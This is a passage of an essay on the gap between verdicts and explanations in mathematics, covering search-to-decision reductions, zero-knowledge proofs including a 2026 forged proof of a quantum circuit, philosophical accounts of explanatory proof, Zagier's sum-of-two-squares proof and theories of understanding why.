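The *satisfiability* problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes a given formula true. The formula consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". Such an assignment is a certificate, and Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) remark in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that it gives the verifier much more than the fact that a satisfying assignment exists.

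Suppose that a box gives only the bare fact. It takes a formula and returns "yes" or "no". Its owner has this formula:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not x or not z) and (not y or not z)

Four questions are enough to find a solution:

| Can the formula be true… | Box | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| at all? | yes | there is a solution |
| with x true? | no | x must be false |
| with x false and y true? | yes | y can be true |
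| with x false, y true and z true? | no | z must be false |

Each of these is a satisfiability question, because fixing a variable leaves a shorter formula. With x true, for example, the second bracket requires z to be true and the third requires it to be false, so the box returns "no". The solution is x false, y true, z false. A formula with a thousand variables would take at most 1,001 questions, although it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments.

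Computer scientists call this a reduction of search to decision. It resembles the way the owner of the lamp box spelled out a proof one symbol at a time, but it doesn't need an impossible box, since a program can always decide satisfiability by trying every assignment. The owner also doesn't have to trust the "yes" to the first question, because they can put the three values into the formula and check that it comes out true. If that "yes" had been wrong, no assignment would have passed the check. If the box had returned "no" to the first question, the owner would have had to take the answer on trust.

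An algorithm of this kind appeared in October 2026 in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The paper covers formulas with up to three variables in each bracket, and refutes the long-standing hypothesis that the time needed to solve them must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The algorithm counts a formula's solutions. A count of five would prove that the formula can be true without identifying any of the five, and repeating the count while fixing one variable after another would then find one of them. The algorithm makes no practical difference so far, at least in the version that OpenAI announced at the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that this version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

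The reduction is the best formal argument against a sharp gap between knowing that something is true and knowing more about it. The defender's reply about the lamp box, that its owner chose the questions and recognised the answer, is much weaker here because the questions follow a fixed recipe that fits into a few lines of code and needs no insight into the formula. Adding that code to a box that gives only verdicts produces a machine that finds solutions.

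But the recipe works only if the box accepts questions with part of the answer already filled in. Fermat's test takes only a number, so it can't check whether 91 has a factor below 10. With a box that did accept such questions, three would be enough to find a factor. If the box answers that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5, has one from 2 to 7, and has none from 2 to 6, then 7 is a factor. How much anyone can learn from a system that gives verdicts therefore depends on which questions it accepts, and a single verdict is poor evidence of what further questions would have revealed.

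### A proof that conveys only the verdict

Goldwasser and her co-authors asked how much a proof has to convey besides the truth of what it proves. They called a proof *zero-knowledge* if it conveys nothing else. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed that every problem in NP has zero-knowledge proofs, provided that secure encryption exists. *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs* (Bernstein and Gregory, 2026) reproduces the original paper's method for three-colouring, which is simple enough to carry out with boxes and keys.

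Take a graph with 100 lines. The prover knows a way to colour its points red, green and blue so that every line joins two different colours. She wants to convince a verifier that such a colouring exists, without showing it to him. One round goes like this:

1. The prover picks at random one of the six ways to swap the three colours around. She recolours the whole graph accordingly and locks each point's colour in a box with the point's number on it.
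2. The verifier picks one of the 100 lines at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at its ends.
4. The verifier opens them and checks that they contain two different colours.

In the first round the verifier may pick the line between points 4 and 17 and find red and blue. The prover then shuffles the colours again and locks new boxes. In the second round the verifier may pick the line between 17 and 30 and find green and red. Point 17 was blue and is now green, so he can't combine the two rounds into part of a colouring. In every round he sees two different colours in random order, as he expected.

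If the graph had no such colouring, at least one of the 100 lines would join two boxes with the same colour, whatever the prover put in them. The verifier would pick such a line with a probability of at least 1/100, so a cheating prover would escape detection in one round with a probability of at most 0.99, and in 1,000 rounds with a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The original protocol repeats the round as many times as the square of the number of lines. For this graph, that is 10,000 rounds, which lowers the limit to about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

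The claim that the verifier learns nothing else also has an exact meaning. For every strategy the verifier might follow, honest or not, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that needs no help from the prover and produces results that no efficient test can tell apart from the real ones. In this case the simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different colours in the boxes at its ends and fills the other boxes with anything. If the guess is wrong, it discards the round and tries again. After about 100 attempts per round, it has a recording that looks like a real one, even if nobody knows a colouring. The verifier could therefore have worked out from the fake recording anything he could work out from the real one.

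The recording is therefore worthless as evidence to anyone else. The verifier is convinced because he knows that he picked the lines at random after the boxes were locked, and an outsider can't know that. He has a strong reason to believe the claim but can't pass it on. By contrast, anyone who doubts a Lean proof can run the check again.

A person can become nearly certain that a theorem is true without learning its proof. The claim "This statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols" belongs to NP, with the proof itself as the certificate. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes how a mathematician could give "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain)" evidence of having a proof without revealing any of it. The recipient could not extract the proof because the prover answers only the questions that the protocol allows.

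Of these cases, zero-knowledge proofs separate belief from explanation most sharply, because a theorem guarantees that the verifier does not learn the certificate. The prover still has the colouring, so the case does not support the idea that a system could find such answers without having a certificate for them. The case also bears on the question *why did you say so?* A prover who could answer any of the 100 possible questions about one set of boxes must have locked a colouring in them, so the verifier learns that she has a colouring, though not how she got it. AI researchers have since used the roles of prover and verifier to train models to write answers that are easier to check.

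### Google's secret circuit

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a scientific result. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, calls this a first in the history of science. The result was a way to break a common form of encryption with fewer quantum computing resources. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the requirements as either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Qubits are a quantum computer's units of memory, and Toffoli gates are among its most resource-intensive operations. The team withheld the circuits to prevent misuse.

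The proof established that a certain program had run on a secret input and produced certain numbers. The program took a circuit for the central step of the attack, tried it on 9,024 random inputs and counted the qubits and gates. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof for a circuit that supposedly used fewer qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's unpatched code accepted it. The security firm had exploited bugs in the program rather than found a better circuit. An instruction with an invalid code number carried out a Toffoli gate without being counted, and another trick reset qubits to zero in a way that no quantum computer could.

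Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. The cryptography had worked as intended. The weak point was the one that Buzzard puts first for Lean, that the statement proved may not be the one readers care about. Secrecy makes such an error harder to catch. Anyone who could read the forged circuit would have seen instructions that don't belong to any quantum computer, but a zero-knowledge proof hides the circuit. An explanation, or even a certificate that people can read, provides a second way to check the verdict.

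The verdict alone was not harmless either, since outsiders reconstructed the hidden circuit. According to PostQuantum, Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, thinks the news that a solution existed was itself useful information. He compared it to the case of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. This is consistent with the mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement is true, but knowing that can help a competent searcher decide where to look.

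### When a certificate explains

One can object to treating any of these certificates as the missing "why", because a certificate is evidence that is quick to check, and such evidence need not explain anything.

For composite numbers the objection has limited force. If someone asks why 91 is composite, "because it is 7 × 13" is a reasonable answer, since a composite number is by definition one that can be written as such a product. By contrast, the quotient added little in the case of 123,456,789 and 9, because the statement already named the divisor. But one can still ask why a number has a particular factor. Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides F₅, which is 2³² + 1. Long division confirms this, but it is more illuminating to notice that 641 is both 5 × 2⁷ + 1 and 5⁴ + 2⁴. By the first equation, 5 × 2⁷ leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by 641, so its fourth power, 5⁴ × 2²⁸, leaves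 remainder 1. By the second, 5⁴ can be replaced with −2⁴. So −2³² leaves remainder 1, and 641 divides 2³² + 1. Pépin's test, the factor and this argument all prove that F₅ is composite, but the reader learns more from each than from the one before.

For satisfiability and colouring the objection is much stronger. Suppose that a graph has a thousand points and no closed loops. A list of a thousand colours proves that three colours are enough, and a program can check the list quickly, but the list doesn't explain why they are enough. The reason is that without loops one can start at any point and work outwards, giving each new point a different colour from the neighbour it was reached from. This reasoning also shows that two colours are enough, and that the same method works for every graph without loops, while the list applies only to this one. The owner of the box that answers yes-or-no questions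 could use it to build the list point by point without ever noticing that the graph had no loops.

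## What makes a proof explanatory

The list of a thousand colours and the argument about loops prove the same fact, but only the argument seems to explain it. Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to say what separates proofs that explain their theorems from proofs that only establish them. They often test their proposals on the school formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, n(n + 1)/2.

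### One formula, two proofs

One way to prove the formula is to write the sum twice, the second time in reverse. For n = 5 this gives:

```
1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5
5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1
```

Each column adds up to 6 and there are five columns, so the two rows together come to 30 and each row comes to 15. For any n there are n columns. Each adds up to n + 1, because a step to the right raises the upper number by one and lowers the lower number by one. Twice the sum is therefore n(n + 1).

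The other way is mathematical induction. The formula is right for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. Suppose it is right for some number k. Then the first k + 1 numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, the formula for k + 1. So the formula holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on.

Philosophers disagree, without much argument on either side, about whether the induction explains the formula. Lange (2009) collects their views in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*. Gila Hanna grants that the proof is acceptable but denies that it shows why the formula holds. James Robert Brown thinks it probably explains more than a diagram does, because the passage from n to n + 1 best characterises the natural numbers.

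We don't need a theory of explanation to see that the pairing proof produces the formula, while the induction proof needs someone to supply it first. The inductive step would also work for the false formula n(n + 1)/2 + 7, which only the check at n = 1 rules out.

### What the pairing has that the induction may lack

Mark Steiner proposed the first modern account in 1978. On his view, an explanatory proof uses a *characterising property*, which distinguishes an object mentioned in the theorem from other members of its family. The proof must also make it "evident that the result depends on the property", so that a reader who replaces the object with another member of the family can see how the theorem changes.

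Pairing passes this test easily because it relies on the numbers being evenly spaced. For the even numbers 2, 4, …, 2n, every column adds up to 2n + 2, so the sum is n(n + 1). For the squares 1, 4 and 9, the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10, so the method fails. Steiner thought that proofs by induction usually do not explain. He held that they rely at most on a property of the set of natural numbers, and that the formula does not mention this set. That reading is strained, since the theorem is about every natural number n.

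The account also excludes proofs that seem to explain. The diagonals of an isosceles trapezoid are equal because the figure is its own mirror image and the reflection exchanges them. If the trapezoid is lopsided, there is no reflection, and the proof fails rather than turning into a proof of a related theorem. Lange made this objection with a similar theorem about trapezoids. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu added the example of a proof of Kummer's test, a criterion for whether an infinite series converges. The proof's author had called it explanatory, but it has no obvious characterising property.

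Michael Resnik and David Kushner recount an episode that raises a different problem for Steiner. The logician Solomon Feferman gave Steiner a proof that seemed explanatory and challenged him to find the property. Steiner found it and varied it to get another theorem. But if Feferman had not seen the property, his impression that the proof explained its theorem must have come from something else.

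Philip Kitcher looked for explanation in a whole body of knowledge rather than in single proofs. The statements that a scientific community accepts can be derived from one another in different ways. On his account, the best system of derivations uses few patterns of argument, tightly restricts how each may be filled in, and yields many conclusions. An argument explains if it belongs to this system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* points out that Kitcher never meant the proposal to sort individual proofs of a theorem, though philosophers have since tried to use it that way.

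Induction does better here than Steiner would allow. Pairing works for sums of evenly spaced numbers, while induction also proves that the first n squares add up to n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, along with many theorems that have nothing to do with sums. Kitcher wrote in 1975 that a proof by induction explains its theorem. But the pattern of induction restricts very little, since almost any property can go into it, and this counts against induction.

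Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's account on a textbook by Gregory Brumfiel about *real closed fields*, number systems that share the elementary algebra of the real numbers. One can prove a theorem about all of these systems by proving it for the real numbers, by any method, and then using a general result to transfer it to the rest. Brumfiel refused to use such proofs because "they might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". Hafner and Mancosu compared three methods of proof and found that the account's ranking contradicted Brumfiel's. Alfred Tarski's mechanical procedure for deciding whether any elementary statement about these systems is true is an extreme case. Running it is a single pattern of argument that yields endless conclusions without explaining any of them.

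Lange's own proposal starts from what is striking about the theorem. If the result has a notable symmetry, an explanatory proof derives it from a similar symmetry in the set-up. For instance, the equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, where i is a square root of −1. The non-real solutions of any polynomial equation with real coefficients come in pairs like this. One can prove this with pages of algebra, but Lange argues that the reason is that i and −i play the same role in the laws of complex arithmetic, so a true equation stays true if one exchanges them throughout. Otávio Bueno and a co-author reply that it is unclear why this feature should count as a symmetry.

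Some striking features are not symmetries. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad, in either direction, and then the same digits backwards gives a six-digit number such as 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. It happens because the three digits are always evenly spaced. If they are a, a + d and a + 2d, the number equals 111,111a + 12,210d, and 37 divides both 111,111 and 12,210. This proof covers all sixteen numbers at once, using something they have in common. Similarly, writing the sum 1 + 2 + … + n twice works for every n at once, whereas folding a single row in half leaves a middle number over whenever n is odd.

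In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, D'Alessandro objects to the assumption that explaining a theorem always means giving an explanatory proof of it. If P and NP differ, that fact would explain why none of the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems has a fast algorithm. Researchers can see this explanatory connection without a proof that P and NP differ, so it cannot be a relation between a proof and its theorem.

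### Can an induction explain?

Lange's argument against induction does not rely on his own account. It needs only a few assumptions about explanation in general, and it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the proof by induction explains why the formula holds for every n.
2. Then its starting point, that the formula holds for 1, is part of the explanation.
3. Whatever helps to explain why the formula holds for every n also helps to explain why it holds for 5. So the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5.
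4. One can also prove the formula by starting from 5 and working both upwards and downwards.
5. The proof from 5 explains the formula if the proof from 1 does, because they differ only in where they start.
6. So the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1.
7. Explanations cannot run in a circle, so the supposition is false.

The proof from 5 is easy to carry out. The numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 15, which is 5 × 6/2. The upward step is the same as in the usual induction. For the downward step, subtracting k from k(k + 1)/2 leaves (k − 1)k/2, which is the formula for k − 1.

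Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, argues against the fifth step. The proof from 5 has an extra downward step, so it divides the numbers into more separate cases. Mathematicians seem to count this against a proof. Anyone can check that each of the 98 even numbers from 4 to 198 is a sum of two primes, but nobody would call the list of checks an explanation. The proof from 1 is also the only minimal one, because an induction that starts higher must also work downwards, and one that goes up in twos needs two starting points. Baker compares the downward step to a hex that someone has put on the water in which salt dissolves, which makes an explanation worse if it is mentioned because it is irrelevant.

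This shows that the two proofs are not equal in every respect. It is less clear whether the difference matters for explanation, since a proof with one superfluous part might still explain its theorem, if less neatly. Baker concludes only that Lange has not shown that induction fails to explain, and does not claim that it succeeds.

In *Explanation by induction?*, Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013) reject the third step and defend a qualified "yes". They deny that a general truth explains its instances. Many philosophers would say instead that the formula holds for every n because it holds for 1, for 2, and so on. Lange had anticipated the objection with an example from physics. Coulomb's law explains why the field around all long charged wires has a certain strength, and thereby explains the strength of the field around any particular one. The example is persuasive about laws of nature,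 but it doesn't settle whether arithmetic works the same way.

Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, argues that the inductive proofs that start from 1 and from 5 are the same explanation presented twice, so there is no circularity. It is hard to say when two texts contain the same proof, and Dougherty needs some advanced mathematics to do so.

Lange admits that anybody with a reason to think that 1 is prior to the other numbers can treat the proof from 1 as special. For this formula there is a modest reason. The dots in 1 + 2 + … + n mean "start with 1 and keep adding the next number", so the case of 1 comes first in the definition of the sum. The dots also hide a step in the pairing proof. Writing that proof out for a proof assistant would require showing that reversing a sum of any length leaves it unchanged, which is usually done by induction. If induction never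 explains, the pairing proof contains an unexplained step. Most readers feel no need for an explanation there, because they find it obvious that the order of addition makes no difference.

### Zagier's one sentence

A much stranger proof concerns Fermat's 1640 theorem that every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 1 + 4 and 13 = 9 + 4. Zagier (1990), in *A One-Sentence Proof*, considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime p. If some triple has y = z, then p is x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares. The proof has to show that such a triple exists.

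For p = 13 there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier uses two *involutions*, rules that return every triple to where it started when applied twice. One is a simple swap of y and z. The other, which one may call Zagier's rule, turns (x, y, z) into

- (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x is less than y − z;
- (2y − x, y, x − y + z) if x lies between y − z and 2y;
- (x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x is greater than 2y.

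Applied to the three triples, they give:

| Triple | Zagier's rule | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |

Zagier's rule leaves one triple unchanged and pairs up the others, so the number of triples is odd. The swap also pairs up triples, but it can't pair up all of an odd number, so it must leave at least one unchanged, and that triple has y = z. For 13, the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

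The same reasoning works for every prime p of the form 4k + 1. Zagier's rule leaves a triple in place only if x = y. Then p = x² + 4xz = x(x + 4z). Because p is prime, x must be 1, and so z must be k. The rule therefore always leaves exactly one triple in place.

A reader can check all this in a few minutes with school algebra and still wonder where the rule came from. The computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote on his blog that the proof "clearly works" when one reads it carefully, but "if you look away it seems magical" (*Happy St Patrick's Day and Sum of Squares*, 2009). In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use the proof as an example of something easy to verify but hard to understand. They connect it with Henri Poincaré's observation that most people who follow a proof also want to know why its steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

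Proof assistants do not assess whether a proof is explanatory. Mathlib's *Zagier's "one-sentence proof" of Fermat's theorem on sums of two squares* formalizes the argument in Lean, and Mathlib also has an independent proof that uses complex numbers. *Formal verification of Zagier's one-sentence proof* (2021) formalizes Zagier's argument in Coq, another proof assistant, and still refers to the "mysterious origin" of the rule.

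Elsholtz removes the mystery in *A combinatorial approach to sums of two squares and related problems* by looking for the simplest rule that turns triples into triples and leaves only (1, 1, k) in place. If each new number has to be a fixed combination of the old ones, there is exactly one candidate, the middle line of Zagier's rule. It sometimes gives numbers that are not positive, and small primes show how to handle those cases. For 13, (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1) are the only triples left, so they must change places.

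Zagier's rule can also be shown in a picture, which gives *Windmills of the Minds* (Chan, 2022) its title. Each triple (x, y, z) is drawn as a square with side x and four rectangles, each y by z, attached like the sails of a windmill. The whole figure has area x² + 4yz. The triple (1, 3, 1) is a small square with four long sails lying along its sides, and (3, 1, 1) is a large square with four small sails, but the two figures have the same outline. Zagier's rule keeps the outline and divides it into a square and four rectangles in the other possible way. The triple (1, 1, 3) is a plain cross, which can be divided in only one way, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

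Zagier noted that his proof doesn't provide a method for finding the two squares. Elsholtz gets one by alternating the swap and the rule, starting from the triple that the rule leaves unchanged. For 13, the swap takes (1, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 1), and the rule takes that to (3, 1, 1), which the swap leaves unchanged. Such a chain must end, and for a prime it can only end at a triple with y = z. For the composite number 21, the chain runs from (1, 1, 5) through (1, 5, 1) and (3, 1, 3) to (3, 3, 1), which the rule leaves unchanged. There x = y = 3, so the chain gives the factorisation 21 = 3 × (3 + 4) instead of two squares, which do not exist for 21. This partly explains why the theorem is about primes.

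### A larger number system

Many mathematicians would instead look for the reason in the *Gaussian integers*, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. In this system 13 is no longer prime, because (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) = 3² + 2² = 13. In general, x² + y² = (x + yi)(x − yi), so a prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it splits into factors in the Gaussian integers.

*Sum of Two Squares*, a set of notes on Stanford's cryptography site, gives the proof. If a prime p has the form 4k + 1, then some square n² is one less than a multiple of p. For p = 13, n = 5 works, since 5² + 1 = 26. So 13 divides 26, which equals (5 + i)(5 − i), but it divides neither factor. In the Gaussian integers, as in the ordinary integers, a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. So 13 is not prime there, and its factors give the two squares. But no square is one less than a multiple of 7, and 7 stays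 prime in the Gaussian integers.

The proof using Gaussian integers shows what being a sum of two squares has to do with leaving remainder 1 on division by 4, which Zagier's one-sentence proof hardly does. But the reader must know or learn that Gaussian integers have unique factorisation. G. H. Hardy, as Elsholtz quotes him, regretted that the theorem had no proof "within the comprehension of anybody but a fairly expert mathematician". Someone who has never met complex numbers can check Zagier's proof but would get nothing from the one using Gaussian integers.

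The Gaussian integers are also a good test for the oldest kind of account, according to which an explanatory proof derives a theorem from its *grounds*, the truths that make it true. This account applies Aristotle's idea about the planets to mathematics. In the fifth century Proclus used it to criticise Euclid, who proved that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by extending one side. Proclus objected that the angles have this sum whether or not anybody extends a side, so the extension cannot be the reason. In the nineteenth century Bernard Bolzano held that mathematical truths stand in an objective order of ground and consequence, and he tried to rewrite parts of mathematics to follow it. One result was a proof of the intermediate value theorem (a continuous curve that passes from below zero to above it must cross zero) that did not appeal to geometry.

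Francesca Poggiolesi makes the idea precise by writing the proof out in a logical system and comparing the concepts in its assumptions with those in the theorem. In an explanatory proof, conceptual complexity increases from the assumptions to the theorem. The proof by Gaussian integers seems to be a counterexample, since it derives a theorem about whole numbers from assumptions about complex ones. On Christopher Pincock's account, a proof is explanatory if it invokes more abstract entities than the theorem does, which fits this case much better. But Pincock's condition excludes the pairing proof, which involves nothing more abstract than the numbers it adds. Defenders of Poggiolesi's account could say that the theorem was about Gaussian integers all along, or that the Gaussian-integer proof does not explain it, despite being its best-known explanation. Either reply would need an independent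 way of finding out what grounds what. Grounding theorists have less to offer here than Aristotle had for the planets, where the relation was causal.

### The sceptics and the surveys

Every account so far misclassifies some proof. One response is to look for a better account, and another is to doubt that there is anything to account for. In 1987, Resnik and Kushner doubted that any proof explains in a sense beyond supplying information relevant to our interests at the time. They added that mathematicians "rarely describe themselves as explaining". Mark Zelcer went further and denied that mathematics has explanations. The dispute about induction gives these doubts some support, because people who fully understand a ten-line proof still disagree about whether it explains anything.

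Lange replies that case studies of mathematicians' own writing refute the remark that they rarely talk of explaining. Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos and co-workers later examined the research papers that mathematicians posted to a large preprint server between January and August 2009. They found that mathematicians do use explanatory language, but about half as often as physicists do in their papers or people do in everyday English.

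Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Those who rated their proof as explanatory tended also to rate it as useful, precise and not intricate. Inglis and Aberdein then asked 112 mathematicians to rate the same proof on 20 adjectives, and did not find a high level of agreement. "Explanatory" was not among the 20, so this is only indirect evidence about whether mathematicians agree on which proofs are explanatory.

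*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) measured how far mathematicians agree on which proofs are explanatory. The study used nine proofs of one small theorem, that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Sixteen mathematicians in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University each compared twenty pairs of these proofs, choosing the proof in each pair that better explained why the theorem holds. The researchers used the 760 choices to calculate a score for each proof. The gap between two proofs' scores gives the chance that a judge prefers one to the other.

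| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | factorises the equation in short prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | just states the factors | 1.23 |
| Substitution | replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | shows that for any other x the two sides differ | 0.56 |
| Two-column | the elementary proof in much more detail | −0.18 |
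| Taylor series | uses calculus to find the solutions | −0.25 |
| Visual | reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | approximates the solutions by computer | −2.70 |

The judges agreed closely. When the researchers split them at random into two halves and calculated the scores separately, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pure and applied mathematicians hardly differed. This is evidence against the sceptics, since we would not expect judges to agree so closely about something that doesn't exist. It is also a problem for Lange's view that asking for an explanation makes no sense when nothing about the theorem is striking, because few theorems are less striking than this one and the judges could still compare its proofs.

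The ranking of the proofs does not fit philosophers' expectations very well either. Many philosophers have thought that pictures explain and proofs by contradiction do not, but the picture ranked second to last. But the study included only one proof of each kind, so it shows little about pictures or contradictions in general. The theorem was also so easy that all the judges must have understood every proof. Judges might agree much less about the proofs of Zagier's theorem, or about a proof at the edge of research, as Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest.

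### In the proof or in the reader

The most interesting result in the table is the gap between the elementary and two-column proofs, which contain the same argument. Both split 9x into 5x + 4x and factorise, and the two-column version only spells out more of the steps. Yet their scores imply that a judge would prefer the elementary version about 85% of the time. The judges were instructed to consider why the theorem holds and to ignore how a particular audience might receive the proof. If explanatory value depended only on the mathematical reasons a proof gives, the two should have scored about the same.

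On an *ontic* account, a proof can explain a theorem whether or not anybody understands it, while on an *epistemic* account, explaining consists in giving somebody understanding. Steiner's and Poggiolesi's accounts are ontic. D'Alessandro and Lehet defend an epistemic account in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, arguing that a piece of mathematics explains if and only if it produces the right type of understanding. Inglis and Mejía Ramos hold a psychological version of this view. They suggest that a proof is likely to explain if it draws attention to the important part, helps the reader organise old and new information, and does not overload working memory. Steiner's properties and Kitcher's patterns would then be features that usually help people understand, which would account for why they are appealing and why they have exceptions.

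The table favours an epistemic account, though not decisively. The researchers suspect that the extra detail got in the way of expert readers, but they did not ask the judges for their reasons. The agreement among judges is not evidence for an ontic account, because 38 research mathematicians would read a proof about a cubic equation in very similar ways. Better evidence would come from readers who differ. When 16 mathematicians and 32 undergraduates compared ten explanations by the same method, the two groups largely agreed, which suggests that explanatory value does not vary greatly from reader to reader.

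Zagier's proof is a harder case, and the epistemic and ontic accounts treat it differently. The windmills change no step of the argument, but a reader who has seen them no longer finds the rule arbitrary. On an epistemic account, the proof did not explain the theorem to that reader before and does now. On an ontic account, either the one-sentence proof explained the theorem all along and readers failed to notice, or the version with windmills is a different proof. The second option requires knowing what makes two proofs the same, a question that also arises in Dougherty's reply to Lange.

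The choice between these accounts matters for machines. If being explanatory is a property of the proof itself, a formal proof with millions of lines may explain its theorem even if no person has read it, and a program could in principle search for explanatory proofs without understanding any of them. If it is a relation between a proof and a reader, no output explains anything by itself. The questions are then which readers a machine's proof explains the theorem to, and whether the machine that wrote it can be one of them.

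## What it takes to understand why

A proof can explain its theorem to a machine only if machines can understand why something is true. Philosophers distinguish understanding why something is true from knowing that it is true and, more controversially, from knowing why it is true.

### The child and the fire chief

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm adapts a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find that their house has burnt down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy knows *that* the house burnt down, because he can see it. He also seems to know *why*, since a reliable source has told him. But Pritchard denies that he *understands why*, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

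A small child may not know enough about wiring to believe what the chief says, and then he would lack knowledge as well as understanding. An example from arithmetic avoids this doubt. A teacher tells an adult that 123,456,789 is divisible by 9 because its digits add up to 45. The adult understands every word and now knows the reason, but may have no idea what adding digits has to do with dividing by 9.

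Alison Hills uses a moral example. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming methods, and that someone accepts all this on the word of a reliable authority. Asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, this person may have no answer. Hills holds that understanding why something is so consists in having certain abilities, which can be applied to the digit rule as follows:

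| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| follow someone else's explanation | follow a proof of the digit rule |
| explain the fact in one's own words | say what powers of ten have to do with it |
| infer the fact from the reason | infer from the sum of 45 that 9 divides the number |
| do the same in a similar case | infer that 3 divides 111, because 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| find the reason, given the fact | point to the digits when told that 9 divides the number |
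| do the same in a similar case | explain why 99 divides 9,801 (because 98 + 01 = 99) |

The adult who knows only the teacher's sentence can manage the third of these and perhaps the fifth. The last is much harder because it requires noticing that 100 is one more than 99, just as 10 is one more than 9.

### Is it only more knowledge?

On the traditional view, which Grimm traces to Aristotle, people come to understand why something happened by learning its cause. In Peter Lipton's words, they gain "simply more knowledge". Kareem Khalifa defends a similar position, that whatever is worth saying about scientific understanding can be said in terms of knowing explanations. The chief knows many explanations that the boy doesn't, for example that damaged insulation lets current stray, stray current produces heat, and heat sets timber alight. If the boy learned enough of these, he would presumably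 understand the fire too. This view also explains why understanding comes in degrees.

Someone can have all the facts without connecting them. Grimm imagines a father who knows that his son has just eaten peanuts and has come out in hives, but who does not recognise the peanuts as the cause. Someone could tell him the connection as another fact, but Grimm doubts that this is always enough. A person who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293. If a friend adds that this is *necessarily* so, the person knows that too, but still doesn't see why the sum could not have been anything else. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument, then accepts as a further premise that the conclusion follows from them, but never draws the conclusion. A proof assistant with axioms but no rules of inference would be in the same position.

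Grimm's solution is to distinguish two ways of knowing a cause. One is to accept a true sentence about it on good grounds, as the boy does. The other, which understanding requires, is to grasp how the effect depends on the cause. On this view, understanding is still knowledge of causes. Hills could accept nearly all of this, because a person who grasps the dependence will have most of the abilities in the table. They still disagree, largely about whether to call this grasp knowledge.

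Sliwa (2017) proposes a different reduction in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, arguing that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong and that Hills's account of it is too narrow. The claim has some appeal for morality, since a person may judge well and explain badly, but it can't be carried over to mathematics. If mathematical understanding were the ability to know true statements from false ones, the lamp box would have more of it than any mathematician.

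Pritchard thinks people often credit knowledge with a special value that belongs to understanding why, according to Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. Someone who accepts a theorem because of a machine's verdict, even one with a one-line reason attached, is in the boy's position and lacks what Pritchard considers most valuable.

### What would have happened otherwise

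James Woodward proposed a more exact criterion in 2003. On his account, an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The chief can say whether the house would have burnt if the power had been off or a circuit breaker had tripped, but the boy can say at most that there would have been no fire without the faulty wiring.

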